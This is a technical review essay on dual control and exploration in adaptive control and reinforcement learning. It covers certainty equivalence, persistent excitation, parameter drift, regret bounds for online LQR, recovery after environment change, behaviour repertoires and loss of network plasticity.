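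### Why the exact solution is rarely computable

In principle, dynamic programming solves the problem. It works backwards, finding the best last input for every situation, then the best input before that, and so on. Each situation has to include the controller's beliefs about the plant, because the inputs change them.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study almost the simplest case possible. The controller observes $y = \theta u + e$, where $\theta$ is an unknown constant, $u$ is the input and $e$ is noise with variance 1. If its belief about $\theta$ has mean $m$ and variance $P$, then after one observation the variance is

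$$P' = \frac{P}{1 + Pu^2}$$

A zero input leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and a large input removes most of it. Even here, dynamic programming generally gives no formula for the expected future cost.

Wang and colleagues also worked out when a controller can ignore the information it would gain from an input. The expected future cost $J(m,P)$ does not depend on the present input exactly when $J$ satisfies a heat equation, $\partial J/\partial P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\partial^2 J/\partial m^2$. One solution is $J = m^2 + P$, the expected value of $\theta^2$. Later decisions cannot change this value, so learning about $\theta$ does not reduce the expected cost. The incentive to explore comes entirely from the part of the future cost that does not satisfy the equation.

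The algebra gets harder when the plant's state carries over from one step to the next. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through a plant with one state and one uncertain parameter. The best last input has a simple formula, but to choose the input before it, the controller must average the cost over every possible parameter value and disturbance. The last input is a ratio of polynomials in those unknowns, so the average has no closed form. The polynomials' degree rises with each additional step.

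Brute-force computation also quickly becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows. A Gaussian belief about ten parameters takes 65 numbers to describe, so a grid with ten values for each number would have $10^{65}$ points. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) proves that, for a version of the problem with simplified noise, an optimal policy exists and standard iterative methods converge to its cost. This result justifies solving the problem numerically but does not reduce the computation needed for large problems.

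### What feedback hides

Most adaptive controllers use certainty equivalence instead: they estimate the plant's parameters and act as if the estimates were exact. Any learning is then a by-product of control. Consider the plant

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$$

where $x$ is the deviation from a target, $w$ is random noise with variance 1, and $a$ and $b$ are unknown. Under the fixed feedback $u_t = -k x_t$, this becomes $x_{t+1} = (a - bk)x_t + w_t$, so the data reveal only $a - bk$. With $k = 0.5$, the plants $(a=1, b=1)$ and $(a=0.8, b=0.6)$ both give $a - bk = 0.5$. Their outputs have the same statistics, however long the controller runs.

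The two plants nevertheless need different controllers. If the cost per step is $x^2 + 2u^2$, the best gain $k$ is 0.5 for the first plant and about 0.34 for the second. A controller that models the plant as the first one will use a gain of 0.5, observe exactly what its model predicts and never revise the model. If it is actually controlling the second plant, its cost will stay about 5 per cent above the minimum.

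A probing signal distinguishes the two. If the controller adds a random term $\eta_t$ to its input, the plant follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + b\eta_t + w_t$, and the controller can estimate $b$ from the response to $\eta$. With probes of variance $s^2$, estimating $b$ to a standard error of 0.1 takes about $100/s^2$ steps. In the first plant, probing adds $4s^2$ to the loss at each step, so the estimate adds about 400 in total, whatever the size of the probes. Without probing, the loss is 2 per step.

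Persistent excitation is the general condition that the data vary enough to identify the parameters. Write $\varphi_t = (x_t, u_t)$ for the state and input at time $t$. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and constants $\alpha, \beta > 0$ such that, for every $t$,

$$\alpha I \;\preceq\; \sum_{s=t}^{t+N-1} \varphi_s \varphi_s^\top \;\preceq\; \beta I$$

The lower bound requires variation of at least $\alpha$ in every direction, and the upper bound keeps the signals finite. Because the condition applies to every window, a round of experiments at the start is not enough. Under $u = -0.5x$, the sum is zero in the direction $(0.5, 1)$ because $0.5x + u = 0$ at every step. The two plants differ by $(0.2, 0.4)$, which lies in that direction.

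The lower bound resembles Bastani and colleagues' covariate diversity, but here feedback makes the input move with the state.

### When caution stops learning

Certainty equivalence can also produce reckless inputs. Klenske and Hennig compare it with a cautious controller, which minimises the expected cost of the next step and allows for the uncertainty in its estimate. Suppose $a$ is known and the belief about $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $U$ is the weight on control effort, the two inputs are

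$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U + \mu^2}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U + \mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Take $a = x = \mu = 1$, $U = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 9$. The certainty-equivalent input is $-1$, which would bring the state to zero if $b$ were exactly 1. Leaving out noise, the expected squared deviation after this input is 9, because $b$ could easily be 4 or $-2$, compared with 1 if the controller did nothing. The cautious input is $-0.1$, which lowers the expected squared deviation to 0.9.

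However, the controller learns very little from the cautious input, which reduces the variance of its belief from 9 to 8.3. The certainty-equivalent input would have reduced it to 0.9. This is the turn-off effect, in which uncertainty leads to a small input that barely reduces the uncertainty. If $b$ also drifts, the effect can sustain itself. In this example, if drift adds 1 to the variance at each step, the variance rises despite the new observation, so the next input is even smaller.

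The cautious controller is optimal when only one step remains, because new information can no longer be used. For the case with two steps left, Klenske and Hennig computed the expected cost of each possible first input by sampling and found the lowest costs on either side of zero, so the best controller applies a nonzero input to learn how the plant responds.

Engineers have approximated this behaviour by adding perturbation signals, setting a minimum input size and adding an uncertainty penalty to the cost function. In Tse and Bar-Shalom's 1973 method, which Klenske and Hennig extended, the controller plans a trajectory using its current estimates, approximates how future observations would change the cost around that trajectory, and then searches numerically for the best present input. Pashupathy, Coombes and colleagues apply dual control to robotic assembly in *Dual Control for Active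 Estimation and Path Planning*. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the target's location and has to choose movements that both reduce this uncertainty and complete the task.

Sometimes a controller cannot stabilise a plant without learning about it. Suppose $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + bu_t$, where $b$ is either 1 or $-1$. With no control, the deviation $x_t$ grows by 10 per cent a step. A fixed feedback $u_t = -kx_t$ stabilises the plant with $b = 1$ only if $k$ is above 0.1, and the plant with $b = -1$ only if $k$ is below $-0.1$, so no fixed gain stabilises both.

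Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derived an explicit controller for problems of this kind. It assumes the worst disturbances and the worst response to inputs that are still consistent with the data. The controller may randomise its input while the direction of the response is uncertain. Once the direction is clear, it acts as if its estimate of the response were correct, which is called certainty equivalence. In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable plant with two states, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile, randomised its input for one step, and quickly learned the response. For a set of plants that includes both directions of response, Rantzer proved that the expected total cost stays below 100 times the total squared disturbance. The proof covers single-input plants whose behaviour without input is already known.

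The three idle steps parallel a result for Wolfe and Plotkin's forager, which did worse with a little exploration than with none. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an exact boundary for when experimenting is worthwhile over a finite horizon, in a model with a scalar state and one unknown control gain.

### Parameter drift and sudden instability

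Missing information does more harm when a controller keeps adjusting itself without it. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed this with a plant that the designer models as first-order, meaning that its output approaches a new level smoothly with a single time constant. The real plant also has a fast, well-damped oscillation that the model omits.

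The controller sets $u = k_r r + k_y y$, where $r$ is the reference it should follow and $y$ is the measured output. It adjusts each gain in proportion to the product of the tracking error $e$ and the signal that the gain multiplies:

$$\dot{k}_r = -r\,e, \qquad \dot{k}_y = -y\,e$$

In one simulation, the reference was constant at 2 and a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ entered the measurement. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation. But both $y$ and $e$ contained the oscillation, so their product did not average to zero, and $k_y$ kept drifting until the system became unstable.

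Nothing corrected the drift because a constant reference determines only one combination of the two gains. For this plant, the output settles at the reference whenever $k_r + k_y = 0.5$, so $k_y$ can fall far if $k_r$ rises by the same amount. With fixed gains, the real plant is unstable when $k_y$ is below about $-17$, whereas the designer's first-order model is stable for every negative $k_y$.

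A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time until instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size at the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time. Even a constant disturbance eventually destabilised the system. Every real plant has some unmodelled fast behaviour and some disturbance, such as electrical hum, so they concluded that no one could use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence.

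In other adaptive systems the instability is temporary. The growing oscillation excites the plant, the estimates improve and the output settles, but then the drift resumes. Engineers call this cycle bursting. An operator may see long periods of good performance between failures, with nothing in the output to show that the gains are drifting.

Persistent excitation counteracts drift in the controller's gains. When the reference varies enough, wrong gains produce tracking errors that push the gains back, so a small disturbance can displace them only slightly. However, the excitation must stay at frequencies where the model is accurate. Rohrs and colleagues also destabilised their system with no disturbance, using the reference $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$. At that frequency the response lags by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforce the error. A slightly larger oscillation at the lower frequency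 of 8 caused no instability in their simulation. Adding fast probing signals to this plant could therefore cause the failure they were meant to prevent.

### Stability without exploration

Designers can also prevent drift without exploring, by limiting how the controller adapts. A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the tracking error is below a set threshold. If the threshold exceeds the error that disturbances cause, the disturbances can't change the gains. To choose this threshold, the designer needs a bound on the disturbances, and the controller never adapts to correct errors below it.

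Leakage adds a term that pulls each gain back towards zero or some other safe value:

$$\dot{k}_y = -y\,e - \lambda k_y$$

A disturbance that would push $k_y$ down at a steady rate $\rho$ now moves it only to about $-\rho/\lambda$. But the pull toward zero continues even when the gain is correct. This causes a permanent error and can bring back bursts if the plant needs strong feedback to remain stable.

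Projection keeps the gains inside a preset region. For example, restricting $k_y$ to values between $-10$ and 0 would stop the drift in Rohrs and colleagues' plant well before $-17$. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to make adaptive controllers robust to unmodelled dynamics in linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. They intend the method for aircraft.

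A fixed controller avoids the problem by not adapting. A fixed gain of 0.42 performs within 2 per cent of the optimum on both the plants $(1,1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The probing described earlier would take around 10,000 steps to match this gain's cumulative performance. Exploration is more valuable when the possible plants differ more, and in Rantzer's problem no fixed linear controller works.

An industrial case study also found little benefit from deliberate probing. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) compares an adaptive controller with a dual controller on a process where the goal is to finish a batch as quickly as possible. Both came very close to the best possible performance, with the adaptive controller finishing in 9.27 hours. The dual controller probed only in the first two sampling intervals and needed much more computation. The study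 concluded that dual control would not be essential for this plant.

But a fixed controller is not automatically robust, even if it is optimal for the designer's model. The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, the optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise when the controller has only noisy measurements. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies feedback to the estimate. If a controller can measure the full state, the optimal design tolerates an actuator half or twice as strong as the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller must rely on estimates.

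Doyle's counterexample has two states:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are noise, and the cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. If the actuator is really $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the intensity of $w$. With $q = \sigma = 1$, an actuator 6 per cent too strong destabilises the optimal controller. With $q = \sigma = 10{,}000$, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. Every step of the optimisation is correct, but the cost function contains no penalty for relying on an exact model.

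Doyle's regulator does not learn, so his result is not evidence about exploration itself. But an adaptive controller that acts by certainty equivalence could be fragile in the same way, because it designs its control as if its estimated model were exact. Probing would have to measure the actuator's strength to within a few per cent in the milder case and far more precisely in the other. Doyle instead suggested giving up some optimality by designing the filter for more noise than the plant has.

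### How fast probing can fade

Theorists know how much probing is worthwhile when a plant is linear and unchanging. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, the controller observes the full state of a plant $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$ with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$, and minimises the sum of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the best achievable regret over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Researchers had hoped for order $\log T$, as in bandits with fixed rewards.

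Their lower bound generalises the example of two indistinguishable plants. Suppose two plants look identical under the best feedback for one of them, but their values of $b$ differ by $\delta$. If the controller treats them alike, it uses the wrong gain on one and loses order $\delta^2$ per step, or $\delta^2 T$ in total. To tell them apart, it needs probes whose squares add up to about $1/\delta^2$, which add about that much to its loss. If $\delta^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, both losses are of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the controller must lose at least that order on one of the plants. For plants with many dimensions, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, where $d_u$ and $d_x$ are the numbers of inputs and states.

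Simchowitz and Foster matched this bound with a simple method. Starting from a controller known to stabilise the plant, they divide time into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each epoch, the controller re-estimates $A$ and $B$ and computes the certainty-equivalent feedback. Throughout the epoch, it adds independent random noise to every input, with variance proportional to one over the square root of the epoch's length. The variance therefore falls by about 30 per cent from one epoch to the next. The controller can learn the combined effect of $A$ and the feedback from the plant's own disturbances, at a rate that would allow logarithmic regret. It needs probing only to estimate the parameter directions that it cannot identify under feedback alone.

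This undirected noise resembles epsilon-greedy exploration, which can take time exponential in the planning horizon in general MDPs. In a linear plant, however, undirected noise achieves the best order of regret, because noise on every input causes variation in all the directions that feedback suppresses. Better-directed probing can still reduce the constant factors in the regret. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes methods that excite the plant specifically to reduce the uncertainty that limits a robust controller. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) modifies the cost with an exploration bonus for uncertainty, and the controller remains about as easy to compute as in ordinary LQR.

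Some LQR problems need no continued probing. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) considers costs that leave some or all inputs unpenalised. If control effort is free in the plant with one state, the best gain is $k = a/b$, which cancels the deviation in one step. Data collected under this feedback still can't identify $a$ and $b$ separately, but there is no need to distinguish the plants that look alike under this gain, because they all have the same ratio $a/b$ and therefore the same best controller.

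Vignola and colleagues proved that whenever the hidden directions are harmless in this sense, an initial period of probing followed by pure certainty equivalence has expected regret of order $\log^2 T$. Leaving out constants, that is about 190 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. The length of the probing period grows only as $\log T$. The controller also has a known stabilising feedback and switches to it permanently if the state or the computed gain becomes too large. They also proved a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ around a plant where a hidden direction does affect the best controller.

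### When the plant keeps changing

These schedules assume that $A$ and $B$ are constant. If the probing variance falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, it is about 0.001 after a million steps, ignoring constants. Suppose the plant then changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. At that level of probing, estimating $b$ to a standard error of 0.1 would take about 100,000 new observations, even if the controller discarded its old data immediately. The change also doesn't affect the plant's ordinary behaviour at $k = 0.5$, so a detector that monitored only the usual output would miss it. To track such changes, the controller has to keep its probing above some minimum.

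Guarantees for changing plants depend on how predictable the changes are. *Learning to Control under Time-Varying Environment* (2022) studies dynamic regret over repeated episodes in which $A$ and $B$ change slowly. Its method recomputes an optimistic controller from the current estimates at each step. According to the paper, the natural choice would be to apply no input if slow change were not assumed.

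*Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves a lower bound for less predictable change. If $\sigma^2$ measures how much the plant varies over time, then on some problems every algorithm has expected regret of at least order $T\sigma$, even relative to a single fixed policy that responds to past disturbances. For a fixed amount of variability, regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and no amount of exploration brings the average regret per step to zero.

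## How agents recover after their environment changes

The guarantees for bandits and linear plants apply to agents whose knowledge can be stored in a table or a pair of matrices. An agent built on a neural network must also explore to find out what has changed, but exploration alone may not restore its performance. It recovers faster if it has already learned other ways to do the task, and it cannot recover if its network has lost the ability to learn.

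### Why agents get stuck when exploration fades

In a task with many states, a better course of action may begin with several moves that all look bad. Suppose an agent has four possible moves in each state, and the only way around a new obstacle starts with three particular moves that it rates as inferior. An epsilon-greedy agent makes all three in a row with a probability of about $(\varepsilon/4)^3$. That is about once in 2,400 attempts at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and about once in 64 million if $\varepsilon$ has decayed to 0.01.

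Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, found that DQN, which usually explores with a fading $\varepsilon$, recovers badly when rewards change. In their simulated world, an agent at first earned 1 for collecting a green item and lost 1 for a red one. During runs of two million steps, the researchers swapped these rewards abruptly or gradually, every 100,000 or every million steps. DQN broke down under all four schedules. PPO, which updates a stochastic policy in small increments, adapted well to gradual swaps over a million steps and had most trouble with abrupt swaps every 100,000.

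DQN struggled after a swap partly because its exploration had faded and partly because its replay buffer, the store of past experience it learns from, still held rewards from before the swap. When the experimenters shrank the buffer and restarted exploration at each change, DQN recovered from abrupt swaps a million steps apart, but they had to know when the changes would come. A version of DQN with a permanent entropy bonus worked without that information and coped better than ordinary DQN with changes in what the agent saw, but it still did worse than PPO.

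The same narrowing happens without a schedule. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to push an object, a policy usually draws each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. Lin, Guo and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (2019) that if the agent learns the curve's width by trial and error in a fixed environment, the curve shrinks towards a single value. If the environment then changes, the agent may never receive the reward it needs to learn to widen the curve again.

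### Exploration triggered by failure or surprise

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to make the width depend on how well the agent expects to do. Suppose any action within an interval of width $w$ earns 1 and every other action earns 0. If the nearest edge of the interval is a distance $d$ from the agent's preferred action, the standard deviation that gives the best chance of reward is

$$\sigma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2dw + w^2}{2\ln(1 + w/d)}}$$

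The agent doesn't know $d$, but when $d$ is much larger than $w$ the formula reduces to

$$\sigma^* \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt{2\pi e}\;V}$$

where $V$ is the probability of reward under the present policy. If that probability falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the agent should vary its actions ten times as widely.

In the simplest test, the rewarded interval ran from −10 to −1 and then jumped to between 1 and 10. A policy that had settled on a mean of −5.5 with a standard deviation of 1 would hit the new interval about once in 25 billion tries. With the same mean and the best standard deviation, about 10.7, it would succeed on one try in five. In the experiment, an ordinary policy learned nothing more after the jump, while the adaptive one quickly widened its range and recovered.

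Lin and colleagues then tried four simulated robot tasks, including throwing a ball into a basket and sliding an object to a goal. Halfway through training, they changed properties such as the position or mass of the objects. Agents with adaptive variance recovered faster than agents with a fixed or ordinarily learned variance. The adaptive agents also beat agents that were given the time of the change but restarted learning from scratch, so old experience was still useful. A curiosity-based method did equally well at catching a ball in a cup, but its learning was unstable in other tasks.

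An agent can detect a fall in reward with little computation, but this would not have alerted the courier to the bypass, because her usual road was no slower than before. The method also assumes that full success remains possible, so an agent whose task had become impossible would keep exploring widely with no benefit.

Surprise is a broader trigger. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, let an agent alternate between exploiting and exploring for a stretch of perhaps 100 steps. One of their triggers compares what the agent expected with what it got over the last $k$ steps:

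$$D = \left| V(s_0) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{i-1} R_i - \gamma^k V(s_k) \right|$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent expects from state $s$ onwards, $R_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Ignoring the discount, if an agent expected 10, has received 2 and now expects 3 more, the discrepancy is 5. Outcomes that are better than expected also count as discrepancies, but the agent can only detect those it encounters.

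The size of $D$ varies between tasks, so the algorithm keeps adjusting its threshold to keep the average switching rate near a target. After a lasting change, the threshold would rise along with the surprises, so the extra exploration would be temporary. In seven Atari games, switching modes within an episode produced higher scores than ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration or choosing one mode for a whole episode. The games did not change, so these scores are not evidence about recovery.

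Switching also concentrates the risks of exploration. ICLR Blogposts' *Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* uses ten Atari games to compare agents that switch between exploring and exploiting with agents that scatter exploratory actions throughout. The switching agents earned about 95 per cent of their reward while exploiting, compared with 90 per cent for the others. Their episodes also ended more often just after a period of exploration. An agent that has to explore again after a change could time its exploration to avoid states where a mistake would end the task.

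Steinparz and colleagues' own method, reactive exploration, directs the agent towards whatever has changed. One network predicts the next observation and another predicts the next reward. The agent then learns from a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{obs}} + \beta\, r_{\text{rew}} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{obs}}$ and $r_{\text{rew}}$ are the two prediction errors. While the world stays the same, the errors shrink as the predictions improve. When part of it changes, the errors there jump, and the agent earns a bonus for going back.

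The experimenters changed the colours of the background and the items every 500,000 steps. Plain PPO failed under the new colours but returned to its earlier performance as soon as the old ones came back, so it had not forgotten the original task. With $\alpha = 0.85$ and $\beta = 0$, which gave the task reward a weight of only 0.15, PPO also adapted to the new colours. The agent explored too little when $\alpha$ was too low and did nothing but explore when it was too high.

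Vieira (2026), in *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity*, makes exploration depend on a mismatch $I$ between where the agent's behaviour is heading and what its recent experience supports. The amount of exploratory noise is proportional to $I e^{-I/I^*}$, which peaks at a moderate mismatch $I^*$. In a 10-by-10 grid with four rooms, the rewarded room changed every 200 steps. Vieira reports that the agent always returned to 80 per cent of its peak reward rate sooner than an epsilon-greedy agent did, but gives no recovery times. The epsilon-greedy agent's $\varepsilon$ faded from 0.3 towards 0.01 and never rose again, so the comparison mainly shows the harm of a fading schedule. A constant $\varepsilon$ might have done as well. A very large mismatch also suppresses exploration under this formula, with noise at only 9 per cent of its peak when $I$ is five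 times $I^*$.

Vieira also added a related signal to PPO for a simulated two-legged walker. When gravity changed, the average return was 45 with the signal and −20 without it. But the standard deviations were 80 and 37, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Rewarding novelty after a task is solved

An agent that relies on a trigger to resume exploring has to wait for a sign of change. The alternative is to keep rewarding exploration all the time. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) proposes this for household robots that may work in the same home for years. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Random noise varies the movements the robot already makes, and a novelty reward is meant to draw it towards states it has not visited.

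The added reward is $\beta \max(z, 0)$, where $z$ measures how unfamiliar the present state is compared with the recent average. The robot keeps receiving it after mastering a task, because a faster solution may exist and the home will keep changing. Yardımcı set $\beta$ so that the novelty reward in an average episode was a tenth of the reward for one success. When the running average started from an arbitrary value, the projected novelty reward was more than twice the reward for succeeding, which would have given the robot an incentive to neglect its task.

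The first results are not encouraging. On 65 simulated tasks that the robot could not do at the start, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the novelty reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. On ten tasks left out of training, it succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes before training, and afterwards in 75 with the novelty reward and 66 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Each condition had one training run and the environment did not change, so the experiment did not test whether permanent novelty rewards help in a changing home. Yardımcı cites another 2026 robot study in which a novelty bonus did slightly worse than random action noise, with success rates of 10.5 and 13.3 per cent on hard tasks.

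### Which exploration methods suit which changes

*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) compares plain PPO with PPO combined with each of ten exploration methods. The experimenters trained agents until most of them had mastered a task, changed the environment without warning, and let the agents keep learning. Some of the methods normally reduce exploration over time, but the experimenters turned this off, so the results apply to exploration that never stops. They ran each method ten times on each grid task and five times on the walking task.

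The methods encourage exploration in different ways. NoisyNets varies the agent's actions by adding noise to the network's weights, and DIAYN trains an agent to perform several distinguishable skills. RE3 and RISE reward high state entropy. REVD rewards visiting states that differ from those in the previous episode, while NGU discourages returning to a state within an episode or over the agent's lifetime. RND, ICM and GIRL reward prediction errors, and RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings.

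The table gives the average number of steps, in thousands, that agents needed to reach 95 per cent of the best performance after a change. The average includes only the runs that reached that level.

| Change | Plain PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1,500 | 965 | 1,210 | 1,520 |
| A simple crossing becomes a lava crossing | 648 | 588 | 414 | 543 |
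| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,560 | 963 | 896 | 3,650 |
| A simulated walker's thighs double in length | 3,400 | 1,690 | 4,320 | 1,660 |

The third row makes RE3 look better than it was, because only 20 per cent of its runs recovered at all after the lava became deadly, compared with 60 per cent for plain PPO and 80 per cent for NoisyNets. Agents that had learned to run straight across the lava had a lot to unlearn. The experimenters suggest that the noise in NoisyNets keeps its weights less tightly fitted to the first task, which would make them easier to change.

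When the route to the goal became a lava crossing, agents rewarded for visiting varied states recovered fastest, with RE3 first, followed by NGU and RISE. On the walker, however, all five methods that reward varied states within or between episodes (RE3, RISE, REVD, NGU and RIDE) recovered more slowly than plain PPO, while NoisyNets and DIAYN recovered in half the time PPO took. The experimenters attribute the slower recovery to the bonus for doing something different from a moment ago, which disrupts the smooth sequences of similar movements that walking requires.

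The remaining test opened a shortcut by making deadly lava harmless. The experimenters reported that RE3, DIAYN and RIDE did well at finding the shortcut, while ICM, NGU, GIRL and NoisyNets often missed it. The agents' recovery times cannot confirm this because six of the eleven agents, including plain PPO, had exactly the same time in every run, probably because the old route still earned nearly the maximum reward. On a score that combines performance before and after the change, plain PPO was close to the top, with 0.966 compared with DIAYN's 0.970.

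ICM adapted more slowly than plain PPO in every test except the shortcut. It ignores features of the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. This stops random flickering from distracting the agent, but it may also make the agent miss changes it did not cause. Reactive exploration, which Steinparz and colleagues built on ICM, helped PPO adapt to new colours, so ICM's effect on adaptation also depends on the task and on how heavily the designer weights curiosity.

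The experimenters also concluded that, in the grids, methods that learned the first task slowly tended to adapt quickly to the second. This relation is weak in the test with the keys, because RE3 and REVD were among the fastest at both tasks. Many of the other differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison is better evidence for matching the method to the expected change than for any single method.

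### Repertoires of alternative behaviour

Even with a well-chosen exploration method, an agent took hundreds of thousands of steps to recover, and a physical robot would wear out before then. A robot can recover much faster if it prepares alternatives in advance, just as a courier who has driven every street can quickly find another route when her usual road closes.

Cully and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They built its repertoire with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for the best example of each kind of behaviour instead of one best behaviour overall. The designer first chooses features that describe behaviour. For this robot, the features were the share of time each leg touches the ground, rounded to one of five levels. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, each for a different style of walking.

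The algorithm begins by simulating random controllers, each with 36 parameters. It records how fast each one makes the robot walk and which cell its walking style belongs to. It then repeatedly picks a stored controller, alters it at random, simulates the result, and keeps the new controller if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the one already there. After 40 million simulated trials, the repertoire contained about 13,000 different gaits. Many would be poor choices for a healthy robot, such as a gait that hardly uses one leg, which is valuable only when that leg is broken.

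The damaged robot does not have to work out what is wrong with it. It starts from the simulated speeds as predictions, tries a promising gait, and measures the real speed. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then revises the predictions for similar gaits. Leaving out measurement noise, the revised prediction for a gait $x$ after one trial of gait $x_1$ is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x, x_1)\,[\,y_1 - P(x_1)\,]$$

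where $P$ is the simulated speed, $y_1$ is the measured speed, and $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot tries a gait that should reach 0.30 metres per second and manages only 0.05. A close relative with similarity 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.28 drops to 0.08. A very different gait with similarity 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.25 drops only to 0.225, so the robot would try that one next.

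The robot chooses each trial by an optimistic rule like the one used in bandits. It stops when it finds a gait that reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. Cully and colleagues tested five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, and the robot found a working gait in less than two minutes. They also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of damage. The robots needed few trials because nearly all the exploration had taken place in simulation, before the damage. The method depends on the repertoire containing a behaviour that still works, and on the designer choosing features that separate useful alternatives.

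Kumar and colleagues (2020) removed the need to choose features by hand. Their method, described in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trains a single network to act out several policies, numbered by a variable $z$. A second network tries to guess $z$ from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns a bonus when the guess is easy, because the policies then visit different places. The bonus applies only to episodes that are already good enough:

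$$r' = r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{R(\tau) \geq R^* - \delta\}\,[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of the episode, $R^*$ is the best achievable return, $\delta$ is the loss the designer will tolerate, $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the second network gives to the correct $z$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it by chance. Without the threshold, an agent could collect the bonus for policies that were distinctive but earned low returns.

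When the environment changes, the agent runs each policy for an episode and keeps the best one. Kumar and colleagues tested this method on simulated walking and running robots that met obstacles, external forces or failing motors. It was generally more robust than training one policy or rewarding variety without the threshold. But the agent can only choose among the policies it already has, so the method doesn't help if they all depend on the same failing joint.

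Later work also requires the alternatives to perform well. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy and colleagues (2022) train policies to visit different states while keeping each policy's return close to the best. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard and colleagues (2022) store skills at several levels, so that a damaged robot can recombine simple movements into new ones. Yardımcı describes a 2026 method called DRIVE that applies the same requirement to vision-language-action models by giving failed attempts no diversity bonus.

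### When the network can no longer learn

If no stored behaviour works, the agent has to learn a new one, and its network may no longer be able to. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that standard training gradually destroys plasticity, a network's ability to go on learning from new data. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each with a new pair of object types to tell apart in photographs. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves, even though the later tasks were no harder. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

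Dohare and colleagues found the same decline in reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train a simulated four-legged ant to walk while the friction of the ground changed every two million steps. The agent coped with early changes but adapted less and less well to later ones, even though PPO keeps some randomness in the agent's actions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists dead units, growing weights and a loss of variety in the network's internal features among the causes of the decline, and notes that they do not always occur together. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training makes that input negative for all the data, the unit has no effect on the network's output, so the learning rule does not adjust it and it stays dead. The survey also describes primacy bias, in which an agent that replays old experience trains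 on its earliest data far more often than on later data and fits the early data too closely.

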